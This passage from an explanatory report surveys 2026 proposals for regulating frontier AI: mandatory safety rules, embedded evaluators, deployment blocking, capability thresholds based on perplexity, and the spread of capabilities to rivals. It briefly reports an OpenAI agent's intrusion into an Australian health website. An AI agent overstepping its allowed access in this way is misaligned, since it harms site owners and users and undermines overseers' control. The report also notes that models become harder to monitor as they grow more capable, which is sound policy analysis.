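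Australia may go further, as its government announced plans on 10 November for mandatory rules and a new regulator for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation and reporting incidents quickly. The government promised "significant penalties" but has not yet specified which models the rules would cover. It published the plan on the same day as the recommendations of a review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health website.

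### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator or auditor can judge a developer's argument only if it knows what is happening inside the company. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the scope of this duty is uncertain because it depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and has not said whether it reported the Australian intrusion to the AI Office.

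Embedded evaluators could reduce this dependence on what companies choose to disclose. They are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do. Under the plan Amodei published in September, they could visit offices, use internal systems, investigate incidents and study both the finished models and how the company trains them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that they could also publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI followed.

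METR has already shown how useful this access can be. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is about this pace of progress. No outsider could have made the estimate from published test scores alone.

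Mowshowitz thinks evaluators still lack the full access that companies promised partly because of trade secrets. Even with full access, an evaluator who finds a safety case inadequate can only report it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two proposals from June. OpenAI's would not let an evaluator block a deployment, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, somewhat as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. The Institute also points out that much of what such a regime needs, including definitions of thresholds and institutions to do the assessing, does not exist yet.

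### Proposals from September to December 2026

In mid-September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The reported plan is modeled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). FINRA has power because the law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. An AI authority without similar backing could not bind a company that refused to join or left.

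In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Independence would protect safety decisions from the president, but someone would still need the power to enforce those decisions against a company that rejects its auditor's findings.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill by Anthropic. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to block one. This limit is lower than most definitions of catastrophe in the safety case literature,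 but the limit matters less than who has to show that a model exceeds it. If the Commerce Department does, it will struggle to block any model that can't be shown to be either safe or dangerous.

On 30 November, Amodei published a broader outline of what a law should contain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes five elements, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
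- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
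- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety.

The power to block training and internal use would fill a large gap, since a developer can avoid most existing rules by not releasing a model. The last element also comes closest to making a safety case compulsory, because a developer could not justify proceeding with a model that passed a threshold by saying that nobody had proved it dangerous. But Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, and Mowshowitz doubts that the required reports and tests would have "teeth". He can't see how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

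Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. It released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart. At that rate, 14 days would be a fifth of the time between frontier models, and the proposed legal minimum of 60 days would be most of it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop altogether.

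OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Society could revise these limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before continuing past each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main criterion would be monitorability, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

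OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a text that has N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that predicted the text perfectly would have a perplexity of 1. Companies can measure this cheaply, and a model can't easily appear worse at prediction by refusing a task. But the figure depends on the text and on how each company divides it into tokens, so rivals would have to agree on both. Perplexity also misses some gains in capability. The better software in the Naptime project made GPT-4 Turbo far more successful at exploiting flaws without changing how well it predicted text. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, and those tests would have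 to detect gains like this one. The essay doesn't specify who would judge the safeguards or who would stop a company that failed.

Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. A 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. Representative Casar and Senator Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI outright (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A ban would remove the need for a safety case above its threshold, but someone would still have to show whether a model was above it. Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). That may change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the president could still veto a bill.

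### Objections to binding rules

Companies that ask for regulation may want rules that hurt their competitors. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The accusation is most plausible for a standards body that the three leading companies design themselves, and less convincing for rules that would let a regulator stop Anthropic's own training runs. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November essay, so investors did not seem to expect the plan to cost the company much, though many things can move a share price.

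Exempting smaller companies partly addresses the concern about cost. It doesn't help a new company whose first model is near the frontier, because that company would need testers, security staff and evaluators before it had much revenue.

Developers of open-weight models face a harder problem because they can't control the copies. A rule that requires proof of harmlessness would in practice forbid them to publish any model unless they could argue that it is unable to cause catastrophe. Researchers and small businesses would lose out, but the restriction follows from the risk, and exempting open weights would exempt the models that attackers can modify most freely. Biometric Update describes a compromise that Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposed in a November paper. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator of serious cyber capabilities and vary access with the danger, without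 needing a licence for every model.

Some proposals would reward compliance with protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify models and given certified developers a defence against some claims for damages. More companies might then seek certification, but they would also have less reason to look for dangers that the certifier missed. Amodei, by contrast, wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they comply with safety law. He also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than Congress does.

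The Trump administration's main objection is that strict rules would slow the United States and help China catch up, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Amodei shares part of this concern and rejects a full pause for a similar reason. He proposes slowing China as well by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names three bills he wants Congress to pass for this purpose: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. If the controls work, American developers can delay longer without losing their lead. Otherwise, each month of delay reduces that lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months.

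### When others reach the same capability

Even a developer that obeys every rule controls only its own models. ARI's *After Mythos* lists ways capabilities spread without the developer's consent. Researchers elsewhere make the same discoveries, other companies publish open-weight models, and rivals train their models on a better model's outputs (distillation). ARI concludes that safety cases are necessary but probably not sufficient.

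The delay before others catch up can be short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. It measured this with an index of general benchmarks, so the lag in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

The imaginary model described earlier would add 213 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 15 with them, so the safeguards prevent 198 deaths a year as long as attackers have no alternative. If someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model after six months, the safeguards would prevent about 99 deaths over two years instead of 396, because attackers could use the other model for the last 18 months. The developer's safety case might remain correct throughout, since its own model would add no more harm than the developer claimed.

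This weakens but does not eliminate the case for one company taking very costly precautions. Defenders can use the time before others catch up to repair software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, and those repairs still hold when the next model arrives. A six-month lead is much less useful against a new disease, because developing vaccines and building factories can take longer. Anthropic's June proposal therefore combined duties for developers with spending on society's ability to withstand biological and other threats, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

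A national law would prevent rivals in the same country from overtaking a developer that stops, and an international agreement could extend this to rivals abroad. Amodei wants the United States to seek such an agreement with China, but says any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with the risk of secret violations. An agreement would also come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
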